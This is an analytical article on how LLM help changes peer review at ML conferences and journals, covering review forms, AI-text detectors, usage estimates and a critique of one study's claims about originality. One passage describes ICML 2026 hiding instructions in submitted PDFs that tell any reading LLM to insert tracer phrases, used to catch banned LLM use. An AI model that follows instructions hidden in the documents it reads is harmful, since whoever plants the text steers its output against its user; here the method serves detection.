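# Does LLM Assistance Change What Peer Reviewers Evaluate?

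## What are peer reviewers asked to judge, and where do language models enter?

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other researchers in the field and takes their advice on whether to publish it. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) describes the purpose as ensuring the quality, originality and rigour of findings, and catching errors and misconduct before publication. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many reviewers have done part of this work with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to read and write prose. Whether that help changes what reviewers evaluate, or only how their reports read, depends a good deal on what reviewers were already asked to do.

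### From submission to decision

At a journal, an editor reads the submission first and may reject it without consulting anyone (a desk rejection). Otherwise the editor sends it to two or more reviewers, who each write a report and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, often after the authors have revised the paper and the reviewers have read it again. Editors mostly follow the reviewers' advice, but they don't have to.

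Computer science conferences review and publish full papers, whereas conferences in most sciences are for presenting work that will later appear in a journal. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count 24,661 submissions to its 2026 edition, with 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. An area chair does much of what a journal editor does, which includes recruiting and managing reviewers, leading their discussion, writing a "meta-review" and recommending a decision. On these figures, each area chair handled about fourteen papers. Senior area chairs and program chairs oversee the area chairs and decide borderline cases. Some reviewers serve because the conference invited them, others because they submitted a paper and were required to review in return. All reviewers had the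 same four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March 2026, followed by an exchange with the authors. ICML sent out decisions on 30 April and accepted about 27% of submissions.

Machine-learning conferences supply most of the data on LLM-assisted review because they publish their reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts the reports, scores, authors' replies and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, gathered 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large conference, choosing the two because both offer years of continuous public reviews. ICLR had rejected 6,794 of the 10,497 papers in the collection from 2025, while only 201 of the 4,234 NeurIPS papers from 2024 were rejections. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, notes that most journals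 with public reviews release them only for accepted papers, so outside ICLR, researchers rarely see the reviews of rejected papers. There is also little reason to suppose that machine-learning researchers, who build these models or work beside people who do, use them as a historian or a surgeon would.

### What reviewers fill in

The ICML 2026 review form is typical. The reviewer summarises the paper, then discusses its strengths and weaknesses in soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the claims), presentation, significance and originality. The reviewer also rates each of these from 1 to 4, asks the authors a few questions, and gives an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. After the authors reply, the reviewer explains how the strengths and weaknesses affected the final recommendation. ICML tells reviewers to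 judge soundness separately from impact, since an exciting paper may be wrong and a correct one may have little impact. It also defines originality broadly, to include new insight into existing methods and well-argued combinations of old techniques.

Other venues divide the job differently. ICLR asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and whether it adds valuable knowledge. NeurIPS varies the standard with the type of contribution, so a theory paper needs no experiments, while a "Concept & Feasibility" paper must contain highly novel ideas. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, has no score for originality. Its reviewers rate soundness and "excitement", which can come from novelty. For 2026, AISTATS, a conference on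 statistics and AI, replaced the usual strengths-and-weaknesses box with separate entries for soundness, significance and novelty. If the amount reviewers write about originality changes from one year to the next, a new form may be the cause, and researchers have to rule that out before attributing the change to LLMs.

Nearly every form begins with a summary of the paper, which serves as a check on the reviewer. AAAI, another large AI conference, wants the summary to show that the reviewer has understood the paper, and to present the work in its best light before the criticism starts. ACL Rolling Review expects it to reveal misunderstandings. Under ICDAR's *Reviewing Guidelines*, for a conference on document analysis, it should give authors and the senior reviewer confidence that the reviewer understood the paper. ICML forbids pasting in the abstract, and the journal TMLR wants the contributions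 described in the reviewer's own words. These requirements assume that a reviewer must understand a paper to summarize it well, but a reviewer can now get an accurate summary from an LLM without reading the paper.

### Eight things a sentence can be about

Researchers sort the sentences in reviewers' reports by evaluation aspect, meaning what each sentence is about, to study what the reports contain. Wu and colleagues use eight aspects from an earlier annotation scheme. The examples below are invented and all concern one imaginary paper on flood forecasting.

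| Aspect | What the sentence is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the paper does | "The authors train a neural network to predict river floods from satellite images." |
| Motivation | Whether the problem matters | "Many flood-prone rivers have no gauges, so a forecast from images would be valuable." |
| Originality | How new the ideas or results are | "Earlier flood models already combine radar and optical images, so the main idea is not new." |
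| Soundness | Whether methods and evidence support the claims | "The test images come from the same floods as the training images, which inflates the accuracy." |
| Substance | Whether there is enough work | "Experiments on a single river are too few." |
| Replicability | Whether others could repeat it | "Without the training settings I could not rerun the method." |
| Meaningful comparison | Whether the paper measures itself fairly against earlier work | "The authors should compare against the forecasts that water agencies already use." |
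| Clarity | Whether the writing is easy to follow | "Section 3 uses one symbol for both rainfall and river height." |

Wu and colleagues labelled 188,198 reports with software that splits each report into sentences and represents every word by a vector *e*, a list of numbers that encodes the word in its context. A trained layer then computes *p* = softmax(*We* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned weights and softmax scales the results into probabilities, one for each aspect. Every aspect except summary is also labelled positive or negative. In a human check, 92.75% of the labels were correct. The software produces a tally for each report, such as two mentions of summary, one favourable mention of originality and one complaint about clarity.

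A tally like this measures how much space a review gives each topic, which is a poor guide to how much the topic matters to the verdict. The one sentence on originality in the table could by itself get the flood paper rejected, while ten remarks on notation would not.

### Kinds of help

"Using an LLM" covers very different things, and it helps to set them out by how much of the judgement the reviewer hands over.

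Polishing hands the least work to the model, because the reviewer has written the report and the model only corrects the English. It was also the most common use that reviewers reported to Kim and colleagues after ICML 2026. Reviewers hand over more when they ask the model to explain the paper, whether they are looking up a forgotten piece of notation, which TMLR expressly allows, or asking what the main idea is. Asking for the main idea can change what the reviewer evaluates, because a reviewer who accepts the model's account of the contribution will then judge that account. Searching for related work directly affects the judgment of originality, because a search that misses the closest earlier paper makes the idea look newer than it is.

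When a reviewer uses a language model to check correctness, the model starts to produce findings of its own, such as a gap in a proof or a faulty statistical test, though the reviewer can still verify each one. A reviewer who asks the model for weaknesses also lets it choose what to look for. If the model drafts the report, it also sets the emphasis and tone unless the reviewer rewrites the draft. For reviewers who could use LLMs, ICML's 2026 rules allowed help with related work but not with finding weaknesses, and did not mention checking correctness.

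This order is rough, because expanding a reviewer's bullet points into full text falls somewhere between polishing and drafting, and a reviewer may move from one use to the next in a single sitting. In Kim and colleagues' study, one respondent reported having perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Area chairs also use the models, mostly to polish their writing and combine several reviewers' comments, so LLM help can enter after the reports are finished. These are all cases of LLM-assisted review, in which a human signs the report. They differ from LLM-generated reviews, such as the labelled one that AAAI added to two human reviews in the first phase of its 2026 edition.

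### The report, the attention and the verdict

The claim that LLMs change what reviewers evaluate could mean that LLMs change what reports say, what reviewers attend to while reading, or what decides the verdict; one of these can change without the others.

Suppose a reviewer reads the flood paper, decides the idea is old, scores it 2 out of 6, and then asks an LLM to turn some notes into a report. The LLM expands one sentence of summary into six, so originality takes up a smaller share of the report than it did of the notes. But the reviewer had already evaluated the paper, and the reason for rejecting it is the same. A second reviewer asks the LLM for weaknesses before forming a view, gets a list of missing experiments, and spends the evening checking them without considering whether the idea is new. This reviewer may also give the paper a 2, and the two reports could cover much the same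 mix of aspects, but the LLM changed what the reviewer evaluated only in the second case.

Most studies observe only the report, because that is what conferences publish. To learn what reviewers pay attention to, researchers would have to watch them work, question them, or run an experiment in which only some reviewers have LLM help. Scores and decisions are easier to obtain, and a randomised trial can show whether a policy on LLM use changes them. But researchers cannot tell from a score why a reviewer gave it, and the reasons the reviewer writes down may not be the ones that determined it. Respondents described inappropriate uses of LLMs to Kim and colleagues, including having an LLM justify a recommendation the reviewer had already settled on, where the LLM's help changes the report but not the recommendation.

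### Reviewers before LLMs

Any change has to be measured against what reviewers did unaided, and unaided reviewers rarely raised the same problems. Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg compared reviews of the same psychology papers in 1990. According to Hubbard's *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?*, they found that two independent reviews typically had no critical point in common. Gusev found a similar pattern in much later machine learning reviews, using an LLM to extract and match the problems raised in ICLR reviews. In the 2020 to 2023 editions, whose reviews predate ChatGPT, a review raised a little over seven problems, and two reviews of the same paper shared about half a problem on average. Since shared problems come in whole numbers, at least half of such pairs must have shared none.

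Reviewers agreed little better on verdicts. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a mean kappa of about 0.17 for journal manuscripts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

Low agreement on the verdict is hard to defend, because it means that whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviewed it. Low overlap in criticism is easier to defend, because two reviewers who each find a different real fault help the editor more than two who find the same one. This is much of the reason for having several reviewers. Hubbard adds a warning relevant to originality, citing earlier research which suggests that papers with controversial findings would be harder to publish if editors insisted on consensus.

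The best evidence on grants indicates that reviewers working without language models rewarded originality only up to a point. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a funding competition at an American medical school and randomly assigned 142 researchers to 150 short proposals, which gave 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, but highly novel proposals scored low enough to make the overall relationship negative. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The experiment could randomise who read each proposal but not how novel it was, so it cannot rule out that very novel proposals are worse bets on average.

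Journals, by contrast, accepted novel manuscripts more often in one large study. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined the files on some 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the rejected ones. They scored a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers contributed little to this difference. Their recommendations barely varied with novelty in the pooled data, although reviewers at the physics journals did favour it. Editors sent novel manuscripts out for review more often, and accepted more of them even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty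 in Science*, found that novel papers tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than one would expect, but they studied only published papers and so could not tell who had rejected a paper.

The two main results conflict less than they appear to. A grant proposal describes work not yet done, whereas a manuscript includes results that can persuade a sceptic, an explanation that Teplitskiy and colleagues consider. How novelty is measured also matters, since an unusual reference list is at best a proxy for what a reviewer means by a new idea. Conference papers, like manuscripts, report completed work, but neither study covers them. Even if area chairs favour novel work as journal editors do, they depend heavily on the reviewers' reports to identify which of their fourteen papers are novel.

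Some remarks on originality are unhelpful. ACL Rolling Review lists calling a paper "not novel" without giving a reference among the common faults of reviews, and cautions reviewers against marking a paper down for having no precedent. If LLM-assisted reports turn out to contain fewer sentences on originality, it will matter whether the missing sentences were informed judgements or complaints like these.

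## How much of peer review is now written with LLM help?

Researchers have measured LLM use by estimating how much of a conference's review text came from an LLM, running a detector on each review, or asking the reviewers. Estimates for a single conference can differ by a factor of almost four, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured.

### Estimating a share for a whole conference

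Certain adjectives suddenly became common in machine-learning reviews in 2023. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and almost ten times as likely to contain "commendable". Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used such words to estimate the share of LLM text in a whole collection of reviews without classifying individual sentences.

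Their model treats the sentences as a mixture, with a share α from an LLM and the rest from people. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of sentence *x* in human writing and *Q*(*x*) its probability in LLM writing, then the log-likelihood of the whole collection is

log *L*(α) = Σᵢ log[(1 − α) *P*(*x*ᵢ) + α *Q*(*x*ᵢ)]

and the estimate is the α that makes this sum largest. For *P*, Liang and colleagues counted how many sentences contain each adjective in ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT. For *Q*, they gave an LLM the papers and the conference's review instructions, and counted the adjectives in its output. The probability of a sentence is then a product over all the adjectives on the list, each of which is either present or absent.

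Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences and 3% of the sentences under study. Then 0.01(1 − α) + 0.11α = 0.03, so the LLM share α is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. For a single word, this is also the α with the highest likelihood. Different words will give somewhat different values of α, and maximising the likelihood finds the value that best fits all the words together.

By the same arithmetic, the method works poorly on a single review. In 10,000 sentences, chance moves the estimate in the example by about two percentage points. A review of 20 sentences usually won't contain the word at all, so the estimate will be zero. If the word appears once, its frequency is 5% and the estimate jumps to 40%. Using hundreds of adjectives reduces the noise, but one review contains only a few of them.

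Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known LLM share, and the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The estimate hardly rose when ChatGPT had only corrected typos and grammar, but when an LLM had expanded a reviewer's outline into full text, the method counted the result as LLM text. The estimate therefore covers substantial rewriting, including reviews whose points all came from a human. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews. The estimated share was a little higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline.

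*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) nevertheless applied the method to individual reviews, and counted a review as LLM-assisted if its estimated LLM share exceeded 15%. By that rule, 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews were LLM-assisted, almost double the previous year's figure. The cut-off is low for such a noisy estimate, and two detectors gave lower figures for ICLR 2025, 16% and 18%.

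### Detectors and their errors

Detectors built for single texts learn from many examples of human and LLM writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, scores a text in windows of roughly 400 words and labels it human, mixed or AI. MELD, from a 2026 paper of that name by Li, Wan and colleagues, scores each token (a word or a piece of one) by whether it is closer to typical human writing or to that of some family of LLMs. It then averages the scores in the most LLM-like quarter of the text to get the overall score. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that a passage of LLM text would still count when human text surrounds it. A review can therefore exceed the threshold even if a person wrote most of it.

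The detection threshold also matters. In his study of overlapping criticism, Gusev ran MELD on nearly all the reviews and set the threshold so that only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 exceeds it. At MELD's looser default threshold, Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.6% overall and 5.5% for texts of at most 192 words, the length of a short review. Gusev also checked his results with a second detector, GigaCheck.

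The table shows how often each detector flags texts of known origin. The Pangram column comes from *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), and the other two come from Gusev. The test texts differ, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Text | Pangram labels it "AI" | MELD flags it | GigaCheck flags it |
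|---|---|---|---|
| Human review from before ChatGPT | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human review that an LLM polished | 3.1% | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| LLM text expanded from a human reviewer's points | 92.6% | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| Review that an LLM wrote from the paper | 98.3% | 100% | 65.6% |

All three detectors rarely flag old human reviews. The figures in that row may overstate their accuracy, because Pangram and MELD may have had some of the same reviews in their training data, and Gusev's thresholds guarantee the 0.1%. The middle rows are the main difficulty. MELD may flag a review because an LLM wrote it, or only because an LLM corrected the English. Pangram labels few polished reviews "AI", though still enough that many honest reviewers at a large conference would be falsely accused. It labels 74.7% of polished reviews human, so it misses most polishing. It also rarely distinguishes a review that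 an LLM invented from one that an LLM expanded from the reviewer's own points, and that distinction matters most for determining who did the evaluating.

Saha and colleagues found that an LLM sometimes adds new content to a review when asked only to improve the language. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper, did not tell the model to preserve the content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. Some reviewers may therefore have submitted criticisms that the LLM added, believing it had only corrected their grammar.

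Reviewers who want to hide their LLM use can also run the text through a paraphrasing tool. When Saha and colleagues did this to fully generated reviews, the share that Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6%, although it labelled most of the rest "mixed".

To find LLM use without a detector, the organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in each PDF for any LLM reading the file to put two particular phrases, drawn from a list of about 170,000, in its output. The chance of even one false match among some 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, was about 1 in 10,000. The method flagged about 1.5% of those reviews, and about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, which allowed limited use. Both figures are best read as minimums, because the method works only if the reviewer uploads the PDF, the LLM follows the instructions and the phrases remain in the report.

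### From 2023 to 2026

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the best-known figure. Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, screened every ICLR 2026 review after some researchers grew suspicious of unusually wordy ones. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the same detector on 10,389 reviews at the management journal *Organization Science*. They reported only totals because they did not trust any detector on an individual text.

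| Reviewers wrote in | Venue | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CoRL, NeurIPS, ICLR 2024, EMNLP | Review text that an LLM substantially modified | 6.5%, 9.1%, 10.6%, 16.9% | Liang and colleagues |
| Autumn 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Reviews with an estimated LLM share above 15% | 26.65% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Reviews that Pangram labels fully generated | 21% | Emi |
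| Early 2026 | *Organization Science* | Reviews with some AI writing, by Pangram score | over 30% | Gartenberg and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | ICML 2026 | Surveyed reviewers who report any LLM use | 50.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | ICML 2026, randomised reviewers | Reviews that Pangram classes as human-written | 48.2% (conservative), 35.4% (permissive) | Kim and colleagues |
| Autumn 2026 | ICLR 2027 | Reviews that MELD flags | 62.7% | Gusev |

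The 2023 figures for ICLR and NeurIPS are well above the 1.6% and 1.9% that the same method estimated for reviews written before ChatGPT. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, had the highest share, perhaps because its reviewers became familiar with the models early. Liang and colleagues found no significant rise at 15 Nature Portfolio journals.

The 21% figure for ICLR 2026 probably overstates how many reviews an LLM wrote alone. Saha and colleagues point out that Pangram labels over 90% of reviews that an LLM expanded from a reviewer's points as "AI", so the figure likely includes some of these. But it understates how many reviews involved any AI use, since more than half showed some sign of it, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a summary of a report in *Nature*.

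Tracking a trend requires using the same detector every year. Gusev's MELD rates for ICLR are 6.1% in 2024, 17.8% in 2025, 44.6% in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027. The GigaCheck rates are similar for the first two years, at 5.8% and 15.9%, but then barely change, at 16.5% and 16.8%. The MELD rates therefore suggest that LLM writing more than tripled between 2025 and 2027, while the GigaCheck rates suggest that it stopped growing.

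More reviewers polishing with LLMs could explain part of the gap between MELD and GigaCheck, since MELD often flags polished reviews and GigaCheck seldom does. But the error rates in the first table imply that polishing can't explain all of it. Even if every ICLR 2027 review were a polished human one, MELD should have flagged only about 40%. It flagged 62.7%, so an LLM must have drafted or expanded at least 38% of the reviews. GigaCheck catches about two thirds of such texts or more, so it should have flagged at least 25%, but it flagged 16.8%. At least one of the two detectors must therefore behave differently on real reviews than on the test texts. Reviewers may edit with LLMs more heavily than Gusev's polishing prompt did, or use models whose writing GigaCheck misses. GigaCheck isn't simply out of date, since it flagged 99% of the reviews that two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and one from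 the Kimi family, wrote from the paper alone. LLM use has certainly risen since 2023, but the size of the most recent increase is uncertain.

### Medicine and the natural sciences

Gusev also ran both detectors on public journal reviews from 2024 onwards.

| Source | Main field | MELD flags | GigaCheck flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS | Biology and medicine | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| F1000 and sister platforms | Mostly biology and medicine | 29.3% | 22.5% |
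| Copernicus | Geoscience | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| BMC Medicine (to 2025) | Medicine | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| SciPost | Physics | 11.5% | 3.1% |

In the five years to 2023, MELD had flagged between 0.7% and 2.6% of reviews at these sources. The new rates are averages over two or three years of rapid change, so the current ones are probably higher. The three ICLR editions reviewed in 2024, 2025 and 2026 average about 42%. Machine learning is ahead of these fields, but LLM-assisted review is no longer confined to it. By GigaCheck's count, reviewers at PLOS and F1000 use LLMs more than those at ICLR.

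### What reviewers say, and what leaves no trace

If a reviewer asks an LLM for a paper's main idea and then writes the report alone, no detector can find that use in the text. Only reviewers can report it. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 66.5% of the reviewers who had used an LLM used it to understand the paper, and 37.5% used it to review related work.

Surveys have their own weaknesses. The 1,311 reviewers who answered were about 7% of the total, and the best-rated reviewers were overrepresented. Kim and colleagues also excluded anyone the organisers had caught breaking the ban. The overall figure of 50.5% depends heavily on how many respondents worked under each policy, because 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using an LLM, against 22.5% under the conservative one. Among area chairs, who had no specific rules, 46.9% reported using one. Beyond machine learning,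 *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites a December 2025 *Nature* headline that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review. That figure is a share of people, so someone who used an LLM for one report in ten would presumably count.

At ICML, the Pangram detector found more LLM use than reviewers reported under the conservative policy and less under the permissive one. It classed 51.8% of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy as mixed or AI, more than twice the share of conservative-policy respondents who admitted any use. Reviewers who broke the rule had reason not to report it, even anonymously, and may have been less willing to answer the survey. Under the permissive policy, where reviewers did not have to hide that they had used an LLM, 91.5% of respondents reported use, while Pangram found signs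 of it in 64.6% of the randomised group's reviews. The two groups differ, since many survey respondents had asked for the permissive policy, but a gap in this direction is consistent with many reviewers using LLMs only for reading or light polishing.

Every study that compares flagged reviews with unflagged ones puts some reviewers in the wrong group. Some who formed their own view and had an LLM tidy the prose are flagged, while some who took their understanding of the paper from an LLM are not. Both errors make the groups more alike, so the comparison can miss a real effect of LLM help on what reviewers evaluate. It can also exaggerate the effect if the reviewers who let an LLM write for them would have written thinner reports anyway.

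## Do LLM-assisted reports say more in summary and less about originality?

The claim that LLM-assisted reports summarize more and discuss originality less comes mainly from Wu and colleagues. In their abstract, they report that reviews since ChatGPT emphasize summaries and surface clarity more and originality and replicability less, and that this pattern is more obvious in reviews written with an LLM's help. Their detailed results support less than the abstract claims, and a change to ICLR's review form may explain a good part of the shift they do show.

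### How Wu and colleagues picked the reviews

The collection covers 49,613 papers. ICLR supplied 122,942 of the reviews, from its 2017 to 2025 editions, and NeurIPS supplied 65,256, from 2016 to 2024 except 2020. The human check on the aspect labels comes from the 2022 paper that introduced the software, so it covers only reviews from before ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues give no separate accuracy figure for LLM-assisted text. The software could miss some remarks on novelty if LLMs word them in ways that people seldom do.

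To find LLM-assisted reviews, Wu and colleagues used a list of words that LLMs overuse, such as "meticulous", "delve" and "commendable". They assumed that reviews with none of these words were unaided, and ran Liang and colleagues' likelihood method on the rest. They flagged 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 (15.1% of all reviews in those editions) and 5,884 from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024 (18.5%). They applied the method to single reviews, where it is unreliable, and do not state the minimum estimated LLM share they required to flag a review.

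The word list helps less than one might expect because it also contains "further", "additionally", "particularly" and "valuable". A long review is unlikely to avoid all of these, while a short one can do so more easily. The list therefore screens out short reviews, so the flagged reviews are longer on average regardless of how LLMs affect length. The list should also have left the flagged group with more remarks on originality, not fewer, because it includes "innovative", "creative" and "unique", which reviewers use to praise new ideas.

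### What the flagged reviews contained

Flagged reviews were longer than unflagged reviews from the same editions, though the word list may account for some of the difference. Across all ICLR reviews, average length rose, fell, and rose again by the 2025 edition. Wu and colleagues attribute the latest rise to LLMs. But ICLR also gave reviewers automated feedback on their reviews for that edition, and those who acted on it may have written more.

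Summary was the most common aspect at both conferences, with or without LLM help. At ICLR, reviews flagged as LLM-assisted gave more space than unaided ones to summary and substance, and less to originality and clarity. Apart from summary, unaided ICLR reviewers wrote most about clarity, soundness and originality, while in the flagged reviews substance replaced originality in the top three. At NeurIPS the two groups hardly differed, though originality was marginally less common in the flagged reviews and summary took up a slightly smaller share of them.

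Wu and colleagues present these comparisons as charts and do not test whether the differences exceed chance. With almost ten thousand reviews in each ICLR group, I worry less about chance than about how they chose the groups. It would help more to know which remarks on originality were missing, but Wu and colleagues do not separate praise from complaints when they discuss this comparison. Authors lost little useful feedback if the missing remarks were mostly unsupported complaints that a paper is "not novel".

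Summary rose most clearly among reviewers who rated their own confidence 1 out of 5. These reviewers also wrote longer reports after 2023, while more confident reviewers at ICLR wrote shorter ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that LLMs help people review papers in fields they don't know well. This pattern is based on only 113 of 22,245 reviews at ICLR 2024 and 149 of 42,571 at ICLR 2025. Wu and colleagues included every review with that score, flagged or not, and assumed that LLM use explains the change.

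In ICLR's 2023 review template, as reproduced by a University of Virginia course, reviewers chose a confidence of 1 to declare that they were unable to assess the paper and had alerted the area chairs. Such reviewers can do little more than summarise the paper, whether or not they use an LLM.

Within the flagged reviews, Wu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the number of remarks on an aspect and the overall score. All the correlations lie between −0.05 and 0.06, and for originality they are 0.01 at ICLR and 0.02 at NeurIPS. However, the originality count includes both praise for a new idea and complaints about an old one. These should accompany opposite scores, so they would largely cancel out even if originality determined the score.

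### Conflicting statements in the paper

Wu and colleagues make conflicting claims about summary. In the abstract, they report more emphasis on summaries, and in the introduction, a significant increase in the proportion of summaries. In the results section, however, they find a larger share at ICLR and a smaller one at NeurIPS, and conclude that LLM assistance "does not systematically increase" the emphasis on summary. This last conclusion is the better one to use because the results section is closer to the data.

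Wu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of clarity. In the results, they find that flagged reports devote less attention to it, especially at ICLR. But in the discussion they refer to an increase in mentions of clarity, and infer that LLMs help reviewers produce more coherent feedback. That inference would fail even if mentions had increased, because the label refers to the paper's clarity, not the review's, and a reviewer can criticize a paper's unclear notation in an incoherent review.

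It is unclear from Wu and colleagues' text whether reviewers' attention to replicability rose or fell with LLM assistance. They first find that unaided reviewers stress it more, then list it among the aspects to which LLM-assisted ICLR reviewers pay "heightened attention", and soon afterwards name it as something that suffers from LLM help.

They also confuse a review's summary of the paper with the paper's abstract at one point. They suggest that reviewers with low confidence wrote more summary because they relied on the abstract, and that LLM-assisted reviewers may evaluate the summary instead of core aspects such as originality. But summary sentences don't evaluate anything, and a reviewer who read the whole paper may write as many of them as one who read only the abstract.

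An appendix table of review scores also contains a copying error. The rows for NeurIPS 2016 to 2019 repeat the ICLR 2025 row, so the table lists 42,571 reviews for each of four conferences that had between 1,941 and 4,253. The error does not affect the analysis of aspects, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper closely.

On originality at ICLR, by contrast, every passage agrees that there was less of it in the flagged reviews.

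### Fewer remarks, or more text around them?

Some of the conflicts may come from confusing shares with counts. Wu and colleagues use "mentions", "frequency", "proportion" and "share" interchangeably, but these terms are not equivalent when reports differ in length.

Suppose a reviewer of the imaginary flood-forecasting paper writes 20 sentences, 3 of them (15%) on originality. The reviewer then asks an LLM to fill out the opening, and it adds 5 sentences of summary. The same 3 sentences now make up 12% of a 25-sentence report. Measured by share, attention to originality has fallen by a fifth, even though the reviewer deleted nothing and judged the paper no differently.

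The number of sentences on a topic can rise while their share of the report falls. If an unaided report has 3 sentences on clarity out of 20, and an LLM-assisted one has 4 out of 40, the share drops from 15% to 10%. This could explain why Wu and colleagues reported both more and less attention to clarity.

It matters whether the proportion of sentences on originality fell or the number did. If flagged reviews contain as many sentences on originality as unaided ones but more summary, the author and the area chair still get the same assessment and only have to read further to find it. If the number fell although the reports grew longer, some assessments are missing. Wu and colleagues report in the introduction that the proportion of remarks on originality decreased, and in the results that mentions decreased "considerably". They compared equal numbers of reviews, so a total for each group would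 show whether the number fell, but the text does not include one.

### The novelty box on the 2023 form

The flagged ICLR reviews come from the 2024 and 2025 editions. Wu and colleagues took the unaided reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Reviewers for ICLR 2023 had to finish by 24 October 2022, five weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it is safe to assume that they wrote without it. But every unaided review is therefore older than every flagged one, and anything else that changed between the editions will look like an effect of LLMs.

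ICLR's review form changed between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 template that the University of Virginia course copied has a text box headed "Clarity, Quality, Novelty And Reproducibility", where ICLR asked reviewers to evaluate the work's quality, clarity and originality. Reviewers also had to give two ratings for novelty and significance, one for technical contributions and one for empirical ones. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists the same fields, but its *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* has neither the box nor the two ratings. Gusev, whose ICLR data run from 2020 to 2027, found the box only on the 2023 form.

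| | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Text boxes | Summary of the paper; strengths and weaknesses; clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility; summary of the review | Summary; strengths; weaknesses; questions |
| Ratings besides the overall score and confidence | Correctness; technical novelty and significance; empirical novelty and significance | Soundness; presentation; contribution |

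In 2024, originality became part of the form's contribution rating, according to a copy of the question in openreviewer's online repository *reviewer-arena*. Reviewers had to consider whether the paper brings "a significant originality of ideas and/or execution", along with whether its questions are important and its results worth sharing. (The copy mentions "the broader NeurIPS community", so someone seems to have borrowed the wording from NeurIPS.) *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) used a version of the later form to prompt LLMs for ICLR reviews, and that version lists a lack of novelty under weaknesses, as one example of what a reviewer might raise. A reviewer could therefore rate the contribution 2 out of 4 without writing anything about originality. Reviewers could also leave it out in 2023, but they had to ignore a box heading that named it.

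The change in the review form could make reports say less about originality even if no reviewer used an LLM. In a made-up example, a reviewer writes 20 sentences in the main text, 2 of them on originality. The 2023 form has an extra box, where the reviewer adds 5 sentences: 2 on originality, 2 on clarity and 1 on reproducibility. That makes 4 sentences on originality out of 25, or 16%. The 2024 form lacks that box, so the report has 2 out of 20, or 10%. The number of sentences on originality halves, and their share drops by more than a third. Real reviewers would probably move some remarks from the extra box to the remaining ones, which would make the drop smaller.

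The new form could have raised or lowered the share of summary in reports. Removing the novelty box raises the share of everything else, including summary. But the new form also removed a second summary box, in which reviewers using the 2023 form briefly justified their recommendation. If the software labelled some of that text as summary, removing the box would lower summary's share.

Several of Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The two aspects that fell most clearly in the flagged ICLR reviews, originality and clarity, are both in the heading of the box that the review form lost. Wu and colleagues also found a pronounced peak in clarity, soundness and summary at ICLR between the 2022 and 2023 editions. They link this peak to the early spread of LLM-assisted reviewing, but note elsewhere that reviewers for both editions wrote before ChatGPT existed. A form that asked for clarity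 and quality by name, and for a summary twice, is a likelier cause.

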